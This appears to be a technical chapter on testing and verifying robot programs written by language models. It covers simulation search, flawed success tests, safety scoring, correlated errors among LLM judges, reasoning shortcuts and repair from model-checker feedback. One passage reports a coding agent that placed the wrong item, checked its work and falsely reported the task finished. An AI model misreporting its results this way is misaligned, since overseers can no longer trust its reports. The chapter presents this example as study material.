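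A tester can choose the answers instead of flipping coins, which makes rare paths as easy to cover as common ones. The apple program depends on one yes-or-no answer, so two runs cover both paths. For a longer program, the tester can record the answers from one run, change one of them, and rerun the program to reach a new path. The number of paths can still grow quickly, and a loop that waits for someone to appear can repeat without limit.

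Choosing answers doesn't help with quantities such as time and distance, which can take any value. Suppose the robot drives down a corridor at 1 m/s for 30 seconds and passes a door after 12 seconds. It needs 0.55 m to stop, so it will hit someone who steps out of the door less than 0.55 seconds before it arrives. If the simulator picks a random moment in the drive for the person to step out, fewer than 2% of runs will fall in this window, and there is a 16% chance that all 100 runs in a test will miss it.

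A search can use the distance left over in each run to choose the next test. The robot stops with 7.45 m to spare if the person steps out after 4 seconds, and with 3.45 m if they step out after 8 seconds. The margin shrinks as the person appears later, so the search tries 11.5 seconds in its third run, and the robot hits the person.

A search guided by the margin works when the margin shrinks gradually. In the furniture program, the margin stays the same until the fault suddenly appears, so the search has nothing to guide it. A search may also find a failure that couldn't happen, such as one caused by a person stepping out of a solid wall, much as a model checker with a permissive sensor model raises false alarms. Because the search picks difficult cases on purpose, an engineer needs random runs, not the search's failure rate, to estimate how often the robot will fail at home.

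### When the success test is wrong

All these methods assume that the simulator classifies successes and failures correctly. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) examined why a coding agent failed at controlling simulated robots through ROS 2, the standard robot software. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, couldn't see the simulator's success test. The researchers read the records of 413 failed attempts and compared each final state with the test's requirements.

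In 79 attempts, the test had a condition that the instruction didn't state. In another 19, the test contradicted the instruction. Together these make up 24% of all the failures, and 59 of the 104 on LIBERO-Pro. Here are three examples from that benchmark:

| Instruction | What the robot did | What the test required |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | Pulled it out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped before a bottle in its path | More than 140 mm |
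| Put the bottle on the wine rack | Laid it along a groove so that it wouldn't roll off | The bottle's base inside a 22 mm band at the foot of the rack |
| Put the left moka pot on the stove | Put the left pot on the burner | The right pot on the burner |

The last test is wrong. The drawer test is more debatable, since a person who wanted to put something large in the drawer might also say the robot hadn't opened it. The agent's official success rate on LIBERO-Pro was 87%. Reclassifying as successes only the attempts where the test contradicted the instruction would raise it to 89%, and reclassifying all 59 would raise it to 94%.

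These hidden conditions also affect comparisons with VLAs. Chu and colleagues replayed 50 demonstrations of the drawer task, and the drawer typically ended 156 mm out, close to its limit of 160 mm. A VLA trained on such demonstrations can learn to pull the drawer all the way, while an agent that sees only the instruction has to guess how far is enough.

The researchers assigned these causes by reading the records of a single model, and could not determine the cause in five of the LIBERO-Pro cases. They also studied only failures, so their figures don't show how often a test accepts a bad run, which is the more dangerous error for someone approving a program. The moka pot test, for example, would accept a robot that moved the wrong pot.

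The agent's own judgement could not replace a correct test. When asked to put alphabet soup and cream cheese in a basket, it put in a can of tomatoes and the cream cheese, checked that both were in the basket, and reported that it had finished. It had never looked at the can of soup, which was behind a milk carton.

### Scoring safety separately

A robot can pass a correct success test even if it knocks over a glass on the way. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests safety separately, using 200 simulated household tasks. Each task has temporal-logic rules that don't cover task completion. In the jar tasks, for instance, the robot must not lift the jar before closing it. *ManiGuard* also varies the object's colour, the wording, the positions and the room, which gives 1,000 scenarios with the same rules.

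As in the Safety Chip, a separate automaton monitors the run for each rule, but here it only records violations and doesn't block actions. Physical quantities in the simulator, such as contacts and positions, determine whether the propositions in the rules are true, so no language model has to judge whether the run was safe.

Peng and colleagues tested VLAs, but the automata need only a record of what happened, so they could also score the runs of generated programs. Of the runs in which a VLA trained on these tasks reached its goal, between 6% and 21% broke a safety rule. Two of the trained VLAs, π0 and π0.5, both succeeded about 32% of the time and would have been rated the same by a benchmark that measured only success, but π0 broke a rule in 24% of its runs and π0.5 in 18%.

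As with the robot that stays in its dock all day, a good safety score can come from doing nothing. Before training on the tasks, the VLAs kept every rule in 78% to 83% of runs but completed fewer than 2% of them. In many of these runs, they never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

share of runs with a violation = share of runs in which the robot touches a task object × share of those runs with a violation

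For π0.5, training raised the share of trials in which the robot touched something from 41% to 84%. It lowered the share of those trials in which the robot broke a rule from 54% to 21%, so the overall violation rate fell from 22% to 18%. For π0, the overall rate rose from 17% to 24% because the robot touched something in many more trials, even though it broke rules in a smaller share of them.

The same applies to the apple program. If most kitchens in the simulator have no apple, the program will obey the presence rule and the single pick-up rule in most runs because it never calls `pick`. An engineer should report violations among the runs in which it calls `pick`.

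### From the simulator to the robot

Li and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to a physical robot. Peng and colleagues scored their rules on a real Franka arm, in scenes that approximately matched the simulated ones. They report partial agreement between the simulated and real results, and describe the simulator as a useful but imperfect guide to safety problems on the robot.

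In the simulations that Chu and colleagues used, time stops while the language model generates its next command, whereas a real person in a corridor would keep walking. The simulated cameras also have none of the noise, missing depth readings or calibration errors of real ones. Chu and colleagues ran no tests on physical robots.

Similar average success rates in simulation and reality are weak evidence that the two agree. VeBot, for example, had similar success rates in both, but on different tasks. Even if the same 100 programs are tested in both and 80 work in each, up to 20 of those that worked in the simulator may fail on the robot. A more useful test is to run each program under matched conditions in both and count how often a program succeeds in the simulator but fails on the robot.

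The number of paired runs, in which the same program runs in the simulator and on the robot, determines how far simulator runs can lower the upper bound on the robot's failure rate. Twenty clean runs on the robot give an upper bound of 14% at 95% confidence, and no number of simulator runs can lower it without evidence that the simulator and the robot agree. Suppose an engineer has made 300 paired runs with earlier programs, and the robot never failed when the simulator passed. The upper bound on that kind of disagreement is 1%. If a new program then passes 300 simulator runs, the upper bound on its simulated failure rate is also 1%. The robot should therefore fail at most 2% of the time, the sum of the two bounds. The confidence in this figure is at least 90%, because each bound has 95% confidence and both have to hold.

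This calculation assumes that the new program resembles the earlier ones. If the earlier programs only carried apples and cups, the 300 paired runs provide little evidence about a program that carries a pan of hot oil, and the engineer would need new runs on the robot, perhaps starting with cold water in the pan.

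## Weak supervision from several unreliable judges

A language model can write thousands of robot programs cheaply, but nobody wants to check them all by hand. An engineer who wants to train a small model on the correct programs still has to identify them. A simulator is one cheap judge, but a program can run in it without errors and still do the wrong task. Other cheap judges, such as a language model that reads the code, are often wrong too. The engineer can't count their errors without correct labels, so weak supervision estimates the judges' reliability by comparing their verdicts with each other.

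### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The approach goes back to *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016). One of its tasks was to find sentences stating that a gene causes a disease. A user writes labelling functions instead of labelling sentences by hand. One function might look up the gene and the disease in a database of known relations, which is accurate but covers few sentences. Another might match a rough text pattern, which covers many more sentences but makes more mistakes. Each function votes +1 or −1 on a sentence, or abstains. A statistical model, now usually called a label model, uses all the votes to estimate how reliable each function is.

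The simplest label model describes each function by how often it votes and how often its votes are right. It assumes that, among examples with the same true label, an error by one function makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. An algorithm then searches for the rates that make the observed votes most likely. Ratner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding unlabelled examples reduces the error as quickly as adding labelled examples does in ordinary training. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into working software. In its user study, specialists built models 2.8 times faster with the software, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than ones based on seven hours of hand labelling.

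When three judges vote on every example, a formula can replace the search, as Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fast and Three-rious*. Suppose these three judges assess a large set of programs for the apple task:

- A simulator test, which is right about 90% of the programs.
- A photo judge, a vision-language model that looks at the table afterwards, which is right about 77%.
- A code reviewer, a language model that reads the program, which is right about 65%.

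The engineer doesn't know these accuracies and wants to recover them. Let Y be +1 for a good program and −1 for a bad one, let vᵢ be judge i's vote on the same scale, and let aᵢ be its accuracy. The product vᵢY is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is 2aᵢ − 1. Because Y² is always 1, v₁v₂ equals (v₁Y)(v₂Y). If the judges make mistakes independently, and are equally accurate on good and bad programs, the average of that product is the product of the averages:

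E[v₁v₂] = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The left side is the share of programs on which the two judges agree minus the share on which they disagree. The engineer can compute both without knowing which programs are good.

| Pair of judges | Agree on | E[vᵢvⱼ] |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator test and photo judge | 71.6% | 0.432 |
| Simulator test and code reviewer | 62.0% | 0.240 |
| Photo judge and code reviewer | 58.1% | 0.162 |

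Three pairs give three equations with three unknowns. For the simulator test, the solution is:

a₁ = ½(1 + √(E[v₁v₂] · E[v₁v₃] / E[v₂v₃])) = ½(1 + √(0.432 × 0.240 / 0.162)) = 0.90

The same calculation gives 0.77 for the photo judge and 0.65 for the code reviewer.

The equations have another solution, with accuracies of 10%, 23% and 35%, because three judges that are usually wrong agree exactly as often as three that are usually right, so the engineer has to assume the judges are better than chance. The estimates also need a lot of programs. With 1,000 programs, the standard error of the simulator test's estimated accuracy is about four percentage points. With 100, it is about 12, which makes the estimate almost useless.

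### Turning votes into a probability

Once the judges' accuracies are known, Bayes' rule turns any set of votes into a probability that the program is good. The calculation starts from the prior odds, the number of good programs for each bad one. Each passing vote multiplies the odds by a/(1 − a), where a is that judge's accuracy, and each failing vote divides them by the same ratio. In the simplest model, an abstention leaves the odds unchanged. This is slightly wrong for a script that can only vote "fail" or abstain, such as one that looks for `pick` outside an `if`, because its abstaining is weak evidence that the program is good.

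About half of the unfiltered programs that Hu and colleagues generated contained errors, so even prior odds are a reasonable start. If only the simulator test passes a program, the odds are:

(0.90/0.10) × (0.23/0.77) × (0.35/0.65) ≈ 1.45

This is a probability of 0.59. A majority vote would reject the program, but the label model's estimate slightly favors accepting it because the simulator test is so much more accurate than the other two judges.

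| Simulator test | Photo judge | Code reviewer | Probability that the program is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 98% |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 94% |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 83% |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | 59% |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 41% |

The prior odds matter most when the votes are split. If only one program in five were good, the 59% would fall to 27%.

An engineer can keep only the programs whose probability of being good is above some threshold, or train on all of them with the probabilities as weights. In the second case, a program at 59% counts as 0.59 of a good example and 0.41 of a bad one. Ratner and colleagues train this way, so the final model learns little from programs on which the judges were split.

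### How well a model can judge a robot's attempt

The best photo judge is about 77% accurate. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 12 real-world datasets and two simulated ones, keeping each dataset's outcome labels. They gave the recordings and instructions to 13 detectors based on vision-language models and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. If half of a set of programs are good and a judge is 77% accurate on both the good and the bad ones, 23% of the programs it accepts will be bad.

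The detectors did well when they only had to identify which object had moved, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole, a detail that may occupy only a few dozen pixels. On contact-heavy assembly, none scored above 0.60. Letting the models reason for longer didn't help. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised Gemini's score from 0.77 to 0.80. It corrected 223 judgements but made 160 others wrong.

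A detector's published accuracy may not carry over to a different robot. Guardian, a robot failure detector, scored 0.85 on one of its developers' own test sets but averaged 0.63 across *FailBench*. An earlier study had reported 0.89 for GPT-4o on recordings from a single source, but it averaged 0.69 on *FailBench*. Navasardyan and colleagues tested only whether an action had worked, so their figures don't measure how well a detector would notice that a program had carried out the wrong plan.

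The errors are also lopsided. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of the strongest models and found that it tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. This breaks the assumption that a judge is equally accurate on good and bad programs. Suppose a photo judge is right about 95% of the good programs and 59% of the bad ones, which averages 77%. A pass from this judge multiplies the odds that a program is good by only 2.3, but a fail divides them by about 12. The formula doesn't account for this difference. It would also overestimate the judges' accuracy, because judges that share a bias toward "success" agree more often. With three judges like this one, it would estimate each one's accuracy at 82% instead of 77%, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent. The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, avoids this particular problem by estimating separate error rates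 for good and bad programs.

### When the judges share their mistakes

A worse problem arises when two judges run on the same foundation model. If the user says "bring the apples" and the model takes this to mean one apple, the photo judge and the code reviewer will both pass programs that fetch only one. Suppose their accuracies are still 77% and 65%, but because they share mistakes, they agree on 75% of the programs instead of 58.1%. E[v₂v₃] is then 0.50, and the formula gives:

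| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator test | 90% | 73% |
| Photo judge | 77% | 97% |
| Code reviewer | 65% | 76% |

The label model now rates the best judge as the worst. If the simulator test fails a program and the other two judges pass it, the model estimates a 98% probability that the program is good, when the true probability is 28%. A training set filtered this way would contain many bad programs that those two judges both wrongly pass.

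Navasardyan and colleagues measured the overlap between two detectors' mistakes by dividing the number of attempts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average was 0.28, and they conclude that the detectors mostly fail on different attempts. But independent mistakes would also produce some overlap. The two strongest detectors, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, had an overlap of 0.27, about twice the 0.14 expected from their error rates if their mistakes were independent. Two sizes of Qwen3-VL had an overlap of 0.40, also about twice the figure for independent mistakes. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at roughly three times the cost. On contact-heavy assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

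Part of this overlap probably comes from the recordings. If a recording doesn't show whether the peg is in, models from different companies all lack the evidence to judge the outcome, and they tend to label it "success". An engineer should therefore check what evidence each judge uses as well as which model it runs on.

Studies of language models as judges of text point the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a developer or a base architecture, and also if they are individually accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors were correlated even between two different kinds of judge. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent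 number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In a test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) explains that when models got a question wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

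A label model can allow for shared mistakes if the user specifies where they occur. Ratner and colleagues have the user supply a graph of dependencies, marking for instance that two functions are similar or that one usually corrects another. But if there are only three judges and two share mistakes, too few independent judges remain to solve the equations. The engineer needs another source of evidence, such as a scale under the table that registers the weight of an apple. The simulator test and the scale can then form one group of three with the photo judge and another with the code reviewer. If different groups give very different accuracies for the same judge, some judges probably share mistakes.

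Checking some programs by hand is often better than relying on how often the judges agree. About 65 hand-checked programs give as precise an estimate of the simulator test's accuracy as the agreement rates on 1,000 unlabelled ones, and hand-checking doesn't require the judges to be independent. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

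### A counterexample is not a vote

Adding a model checker to the panel as a fourth judge would waste its most useful result, the counterexample. Suppose the checker finds a run in which the robot drives on after seeing a person, while the other three judges all pass the program. Their votes give odds of about 56 to 1 that the program is good. If the engineer gives the checker an accuracy of 90%, its failing vote divides those odds by nine. The estimated probability that the program is good is still 86%, and it goes into the training set, even though anyone can step through the counterexample and see the program break the person rule.

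The judges also assess different things. A photograph of an apple on the table contains no information about whether the robot stopped in the corridor, so the photo judge's vote can't count against the counterexample. A confirmed counterexample should therefore remove the program regardless of the other votes. In the formula, this is equivalent to treating the counterexample check as a labelling function with an accuracy of 1, whose "fail" vote multiplies the odds by zero.

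The checker's veto should apply only after someone has confirmed that the counterexample isn't a false alarm caused by a permissive sensor model. If it is a false alarm, the engineer should correct the sensor model. Letting the other judges outvote the checker would hide the problem, and the same false alarm would return with the next program.

A proof shouldn't count as a passing vote either, since a program that never moves the robot from its dock can pass the check. When the checker finds no violation, it should abstain on whether the program does its task. The engineer should also estimate the prior odds that a program is good from the programs that remain after the vetoes, since a larger share of them will be good.

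### Labelling functions written by a model

*The ALCHEmist* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the labelling functions. Its system, Alchemist, has the model write about ten short programs that can label any example, instead of labelling each example itself. The system runs the programs locally, combines their votes with Snorkel and trains a small classifier on the result. Labelling each of 7,569 medical documents with GPT-4 would have cost over $1,200, while ten labelling programs cost $0.70. An engineer can also read and correct the programs, then relabel everything for free when the rules change.

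The accuracy results are mixed. The table compares small classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained on labels from GPT-3.5 with ones they trained on labels from programs GPT-3.5 wrote. It reports accuracy for every task except text-message spam, for which it reports F1, a measure that combines missed spam and false alarms.

| Dataset | Model labels each example | Model writes labelling programs |
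|---|---|---|
| Cancer documents | 0.716 | 0.968 |
| French book reviews | 0.611 | 0.690 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.311 | 0.346 |
| YouTube spam | 0.871 | 0.891 |
| Financial news | 0.641 | 0.660 |
| Text-message spam | 0.907 | 0.900 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.845 | 0.575 |

The paper's headline average improvement of 12.9% matches the average relative gain on the five of eight datasets that improved. Across all eight, the relative gain is about 2.7%, or less than one percentage point in absolute terms, so the case for Alchemist is mainly its cost. The programs did best on cancer documents, where a few keywords probably identify the topic, and worst on Yelp reviews, where the same words can express praise or sarcasm.

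Images were harder, and they are closer to a robot's problem. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a program to tell land birds from water birds, it wrote one that compared the amounts of green and blue in the picture, which classified the background instead of the bird. Its labels were right 40% of the time. They then had GPT-4o name useful features, such as the type of foot, and used a separate vision model to score each picture for those features. Programs based on the scores were right about 80% of the time overall, but less than half the time on the worst combination of bird and background.

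*ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of Alchemist, compares generated labelling functions with human-written ones. On YouTube comments, the average generated function voted on 59% of the comments and was right 65% of the time, while the average human-written function voted on only 17% but was right 83% of the time. Generated functions also contradicted each other more. Snorkel's label model beat a majority vote on five of six datasets with functions generated from a basic prompt, but on only two with human-written functions. Estimating the functions' accuracies therefore does not always improve on a majority vote, especially when most functions usually abstain.

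All of these tests used text or images. Li and colleagues list learned judges and formal checks as separate forms of evidence about robot programs, and *FailBench* combines its detectors only by majority vote. The example with the simulator test, photo judge and code reviewer is a hypothetical use of a label model on robot programs. Alchemist's approach would probably suit robot logs better than photographs, because a log is already text. For example, a generated function could vote "fail" if the log contains a `pick` but no later `place`. But if one model writes all ten functions, they may share the same misreading of the task, and the label model will then treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

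### Training detectors without labelling every proposition

The state map needs labels too. To train a detector for each proposition in the usual way, people would have to label every image for every proposition, such as whether the cup is fragile and whether it is near the edge of the table. Labeling only whether the whole scene breaks a safety rule takes less work.

*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuPro, which learns propositions from these rule-level labels. Experts write the rules, and NeuPro learns only how to tell from an image whether each proposition is true. Suppose a scene is unsafe when a fragile cup is near the edge of the table. NeuPro trains on an image as follows:

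1. An object detector finds the cup and the table and describes each as a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network turns these numbers into a degree of truth for each proposition, perhaps 0.9 for `fragile` and 0.5 for `near_edge`.
3. The rule combines them. "And" multiplies the values, "not" subtracts a value from 1, and "or" takes a smoothed maximum. The scene is unsafe to degree 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
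4. If the label is "unsafe", 0.45 is too low. Because each operation is differentiable, the training algorithm can work back through the rule and adjust the network to raise both values, pushing harder on `near_edge` because it is lower.

If the label is "safe", the algorithm lowers both values, even though the cup may be fragile but in the middle of the table. NeuPro relies on other images, and on labels for individual propositions where available, to correct such errors. Ye and colleagues report that the learned propositions carry over to new tasks with the same safety concepts.

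UniPred, from *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gets its labels from actions. A language model proposes how each action would change a new proposition. In a table-clearing task, it might propose one that becomes true when the robot puts a toy in the box and doesn't change when the robot wipes the table. This proposal labels every state in a recorded demonstration as false before the robot puts the toy away and true afterwards. UniPred trains a neural classifier on these labels and gives the classifier's training loss to the language model. A high loss suggests that nothing visible in the states changes in the proposed way, so the language model proposes something else.

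UniPred was tested in five simulated settings and two real ones. Its reported success rates were two to four times as high as those of methods in which a foundation model supplies the propositions without training on the robot's data. It also learned three to four times faster than methods that search the data without a language model. Its labels are more specific than NeuPro's because each one concerns a single proposition, but the classifier still learns whatever best predicts the label. If the box stood in the same corner in every demonstration, the classifier could learn "the toy is in that corner" and be wrong once someone moved the box.

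### Right answer, wrong proposition

Rule-level labels can teach a detector the wrong concept without any visible loss of accuracy. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. Their example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its training labels record only whether it should stop. Here is one way the car can get every label right:

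| Scene | Correct action | Learned `pedestrian` | Learned `red_light` | Rule's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Go | No | No | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | No | Yes | Stop |
| Red light only | Stop | No | Yes | Stop |
| Pedestrian and red light | Stop | No | Yes | Stop |

The car has learned that `red_light` means "a pedestrian or a red light" and that `pedestrian` is never true. This is one of many shortcuts. In each of the three scenes where the car should stop, the label is right as long as `red_light` or `pedestrian`, or both, are true. That gives three options per scene, or 27 ways to get every label right, and only one matches what the words mean.

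The mistake matters when a new rule uses the propositions differently. In Marconato and colleagues' example, the new rule lets the car drive through a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. When someone is on the crossing, the learned `pedestrian` is false, so the car drives on.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because every new scene is one of these four. Other rules are less ambiguous. *Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) discusses a classifier that sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. A classifier that reads a 2 and a 3 as 1 and 4 still matches the label 5, but two images of a 2 with the label 4 rule this out if the classifier reads both images the same way. In the car's case, a second rule can reduce the ambiguity. If the labels also record whether the car should sound its horn, which it must do exactly when there is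 a pedestrian, then `pedestrian` has to be right in all four scenes. This reduces the number of solutions from 27 to four, which differ only in the value of `red_light` when a pedestrian is present.

Labelling the propositions directly would remove the doubt, but rule-level labels were meant to avoid that work. Marconato and colleagues say that finding an effective remedy that needs little labelling is an open problem.

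Shortcuts also undermine formal verification, because a proof assumes that each detector detects what its proposition names. Suppose a home robot learns `person_observed` and `door_closed` from labels for the rule "stop if there is a person or a closed door ahead". It could learn a `door_closed` that responds to both people and closed doors, and a `person_observed` that is always false. `G(person_observed → X stop)` is then true however the robot behaves, so a program that stops only for `person_observed` will pass the model checker but never stop for a person. An engineer can train the detectors on weak labels, but should test `person_observed` separately on hand-labelled images of people in an open corridor, which would expose this failure.

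## Using failed checks to repair programs and train models

When a check rejects a program, an engineer can use the failure to repair that program or to change whatever produced it so later programs are less likely to fail the same way. Both approaches work, but repeated correction can also produce programs that satisfy the written rules and do poorly at most other things.

### Four places to put a correction

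Suppose the model checker rejects the apple program because the robot drives off after seeing a person. The correction can go to four places:

| What changes | What goes in | Does the gain reach new tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| This program | A counterexample or error message | No |
| The prompt | The rules that a batch of plans broke | Yes, if later tasks use the same prompt |
| A stored skill | A failure in a plan that used the skill | Yes, for tasks that use the skill |
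| The model's weights | Many accepted programs, or pairs of better and worse answers | Possibly, but nobody can read what changed |

VeBot uses error messages to repair one program at a time. According to NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, ASPIRE also starts with one program, but then saves validated fixes as skills for later tasks. Robo-Instruct changes the model's weights, which also improved performance on tasks outside its training set.

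A correction carried over to a new task does not always help there. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai et al., 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, lists four conditions for an improvement to carry forward. The feedback has to address something the robot still gets wrong, and the part of the system that receives the change has to be able to use it. The change also has to remain useful when tasks or hardware change, and further practice has to stay safe and affordable. For example, a prompt that tells the model to wait for people fails the second condition if the robot has no function that detects them.

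### Training on a checker's rankings

*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* was an early attempt, from 2023, to put the correction into the weights. The researchers used a small Llama 2 model and driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light:

1. The model writes several lists of steps for the same task.
2. A second query rewrites each list using a fixed set of propositions and actions, and an algorithm turns the result into an automaton.
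3. A model checker tests the automaton against 15 traffic rules, in a model of the traffic.
4. For any two answers to the same task, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred answer. Four answers give up to six such pairs.
5. The researchers train the model on about 3,000 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that usually learns from human preferences.

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. If P is the model's probability for an answer, P₀ is the copy's, and the preferred and rejected answers are y₁ and y₂, training tries to increase this margin:

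[log P(y₁) − log P₀(y₁)] − [log P(y₂) − log P₀(y₂)]

The margin starts at zero. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the margin rises to log 4, or about 1.4.

The average share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%. It also rose on driving tasks that were not in the training data but used the same 15 rules. In a driving simulator, the controllers satisfied each of the five tested rules more often than before. The later study that trained on passing programs, by several of the same researchers, reported a gain of about 30 points on robots with different rules.

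Ranking answers by the number of rules they satisfy treats all rules as equally important. For example, at a junction with no stop sign and a light that keeps changing, one controller goes straight whenever the light is green, stops otherwise, and never checks for pedestrians. It breaks only the rule against going straight with a pedestrian in front, so it satisfies 14 of the 15 rules. A second controller never moves. It breaks two overlapping rules that require the car to move after a green light, so it satisfies 13. The method would train the model to prefer the first controller, even though it ignores pedestrians. An engineer can prevent this by rejecting any answer that breaks a safety rule and using the count only to rank the rest.

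### Rewriting the prompt

Fine-tuning needs thousands of examples and access to the weights, so *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) improves the prompt instead. GPT-4o writes each plan directly in the input language of the model checker NuSMV, which tests it against the rules. The loss is the number of broken rules divided by the total, so a plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules has a loss of 0.2.

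A language model then reads the failed plans and explains in words how the prompt should change, and another call rewrites the prompt. The researchers call this explanation a "textual gradient" because it guides changes to the prompt as a gradient guides changes to a neural network's weights, although nobody computes a derivative. They repeat this ten times, with 20 plans each time.

LAD-VF raised the share of rules satisfied on test tasks from 32% to 86%. Fine-tuning with the 2023 method reached 98%, a prompt with hand-written examples reached 80%, and LAD-VF combined with such examples reached 95%. The paper says its experiments use 15 rules, but the 86% matches a result it reports for three rules. With ten rules, LAD-VF reached only 71%.

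Yang and colleagues then tried the prompt on two robots with new propositions and rules:

| Method | Outdoor Jackal | Indoor Jackal | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% | 63% | 75% |
| LAD-VF | 90% | 88% | 85% |

Each score comes from 20 tasks. The indoor robot has two rules, which makes 40 checks. LAD-VF passed about 35 of them and the fine-tuned model about 25, a substantial difference. The arm has only one rule, and the difference of 17 plans to 15 could easily be chance. LAD-VF's prompt also states the new rules, so the test shows that the prompt helps a model follow stated rules, but not that the model would follow one left out of the prompt.

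A prompt has a practical advantage over weights because an engineer can read the old and new versions side by side and remove a change that looks wrong.

### VASO: revising a skill

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, apply similar feedback to a stored skill, such as driving or finding an object. GPT-5-nano writes and revises the skill, and GPT-4o-mini uses it to write a plan for each task. Besides the global rules, which the user supplies and VASO never changes, a skill contains:

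- A local rule, which says what this skill should achieve. For driving, it says that if the way is ever clear, the robot must move at some point.
- A state map, which is code that connects each proposition to the robot's sensors and commands.
- A plan template, which is a short program for the planner to adapt.

VASO first checks whether the local rule is consistent with the global ones. It builds a model in which any combination of propositions can follow any other, then uses the model checker to try to prove that every run breaks at least one rule. If the proof succeeds, no robot could satisfy all the rules together, and GPT-5-nano has to write a new local rule. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a run that satisfies all the rules.

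This check can accept rules that conflict. In the paper's example, a local rule requires the robot to drive forward after seeing a person, while the global person rule requires it to stop. A run in which nobody appears satisfies both rules, so the check as the paper defines it would accept them, though the researchers' software may be stricter. An engineer who builds this check should require the run to include a person and should rule out driving forward and stopping at the same step.

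The second check concerns the plans. VASO converts each plan into an automaton, uses the state map to work out which propositions are true in each state, and runs the model checker. The first template for driving was:

```python
while True:
    if people_observed() or obstacle_observed():
        break
    else:
        forward()
stop()
```

The plan failed the local rule because, if a person is in view at the start, the robot leaves the loop and stays stopped after the person has gone. VASO turns such a failure into a short message, such as one saying that the plan violates `G(person_observed → X stop)`, which GPT-5-nano uses to revise the skill. The messages in the paper's examples name the broken rule but not the steps of the counterexample, which would probably help.

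After ten rounds, the template was:

```python
while True:
    if people_observed():
        stop()
    elif obstacle_observed():
        stop()
    else:
        forward()
```

This robot continues driving once the person leaves. `forward` sets a speed and returns, so this program, unlike the apple program, checks for people on every pass through the loop while the robot drives. The proof still assumes that each pass is quick and that the detector works.

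In another example, a drone had to fly in a square and stay below 10 m. The first plan climbed at 1 m/s for ten seconds, which took it to the limit, and the drone rose slightly further before the next command arrived. VASO fixed this in one round by halving the climbing speed.

### How well VASO's skills work

Yang and colleagues tested VASO with 400 generated plans and 11 rules, five for a Jackal ground robot and six for the drone. Their main result is 97.2% compliance, though the paper also reports 96.6% in one comparison and about 95% in another. According to the project page, each skill needed fewer than 100 optimization samples.

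The 97.2% is an average share of rules satisfied. Someone deciding whether to run these plans needs to know how many broke no rule, which can't be worked out from that average. About 14% of plans would have broken a rule if each failing plan broke one of five, but only about 3% if each broke all five.

VASO scored higher than the alternatives on the same measure. Fine-tuning with the 2023 method reached 93.5% and took four times as long as VASO. LAD-VF levelled off near 85% after ten rounds, while VASO passed 90% within seven. Planners that used a language model without such training also scored lower.

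The researchers then froze four optimized skills and tested each on five new prompts, with five plans per prompt. The new prompts were variations on familiar tasks under the same rules. For driving, the original prompts included going three metres and stopping, and the new ones included following an L-shaped path. On the new prompts, the skills satisfied 92% to 100% of the rules and completed 80% to 96% of the tasks in simulation. The researchers also ran plans on a real Jackal and a real drone, but they give examples instead of a success rate.

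### When the state map is wrong

Yang and colleagues say that VASO's guarantee depends on the state map, which the language model writes and nobody verifies. In their example, the drone must fly no faster than 1 m/s, but the map leaves out vertical speed. A command of 0.8 m/s north, 0.6 m/s east and 0.5 m/s upwards passes the check because its horizontal speed is 1 m/s, although its true speed is √(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 m/s.

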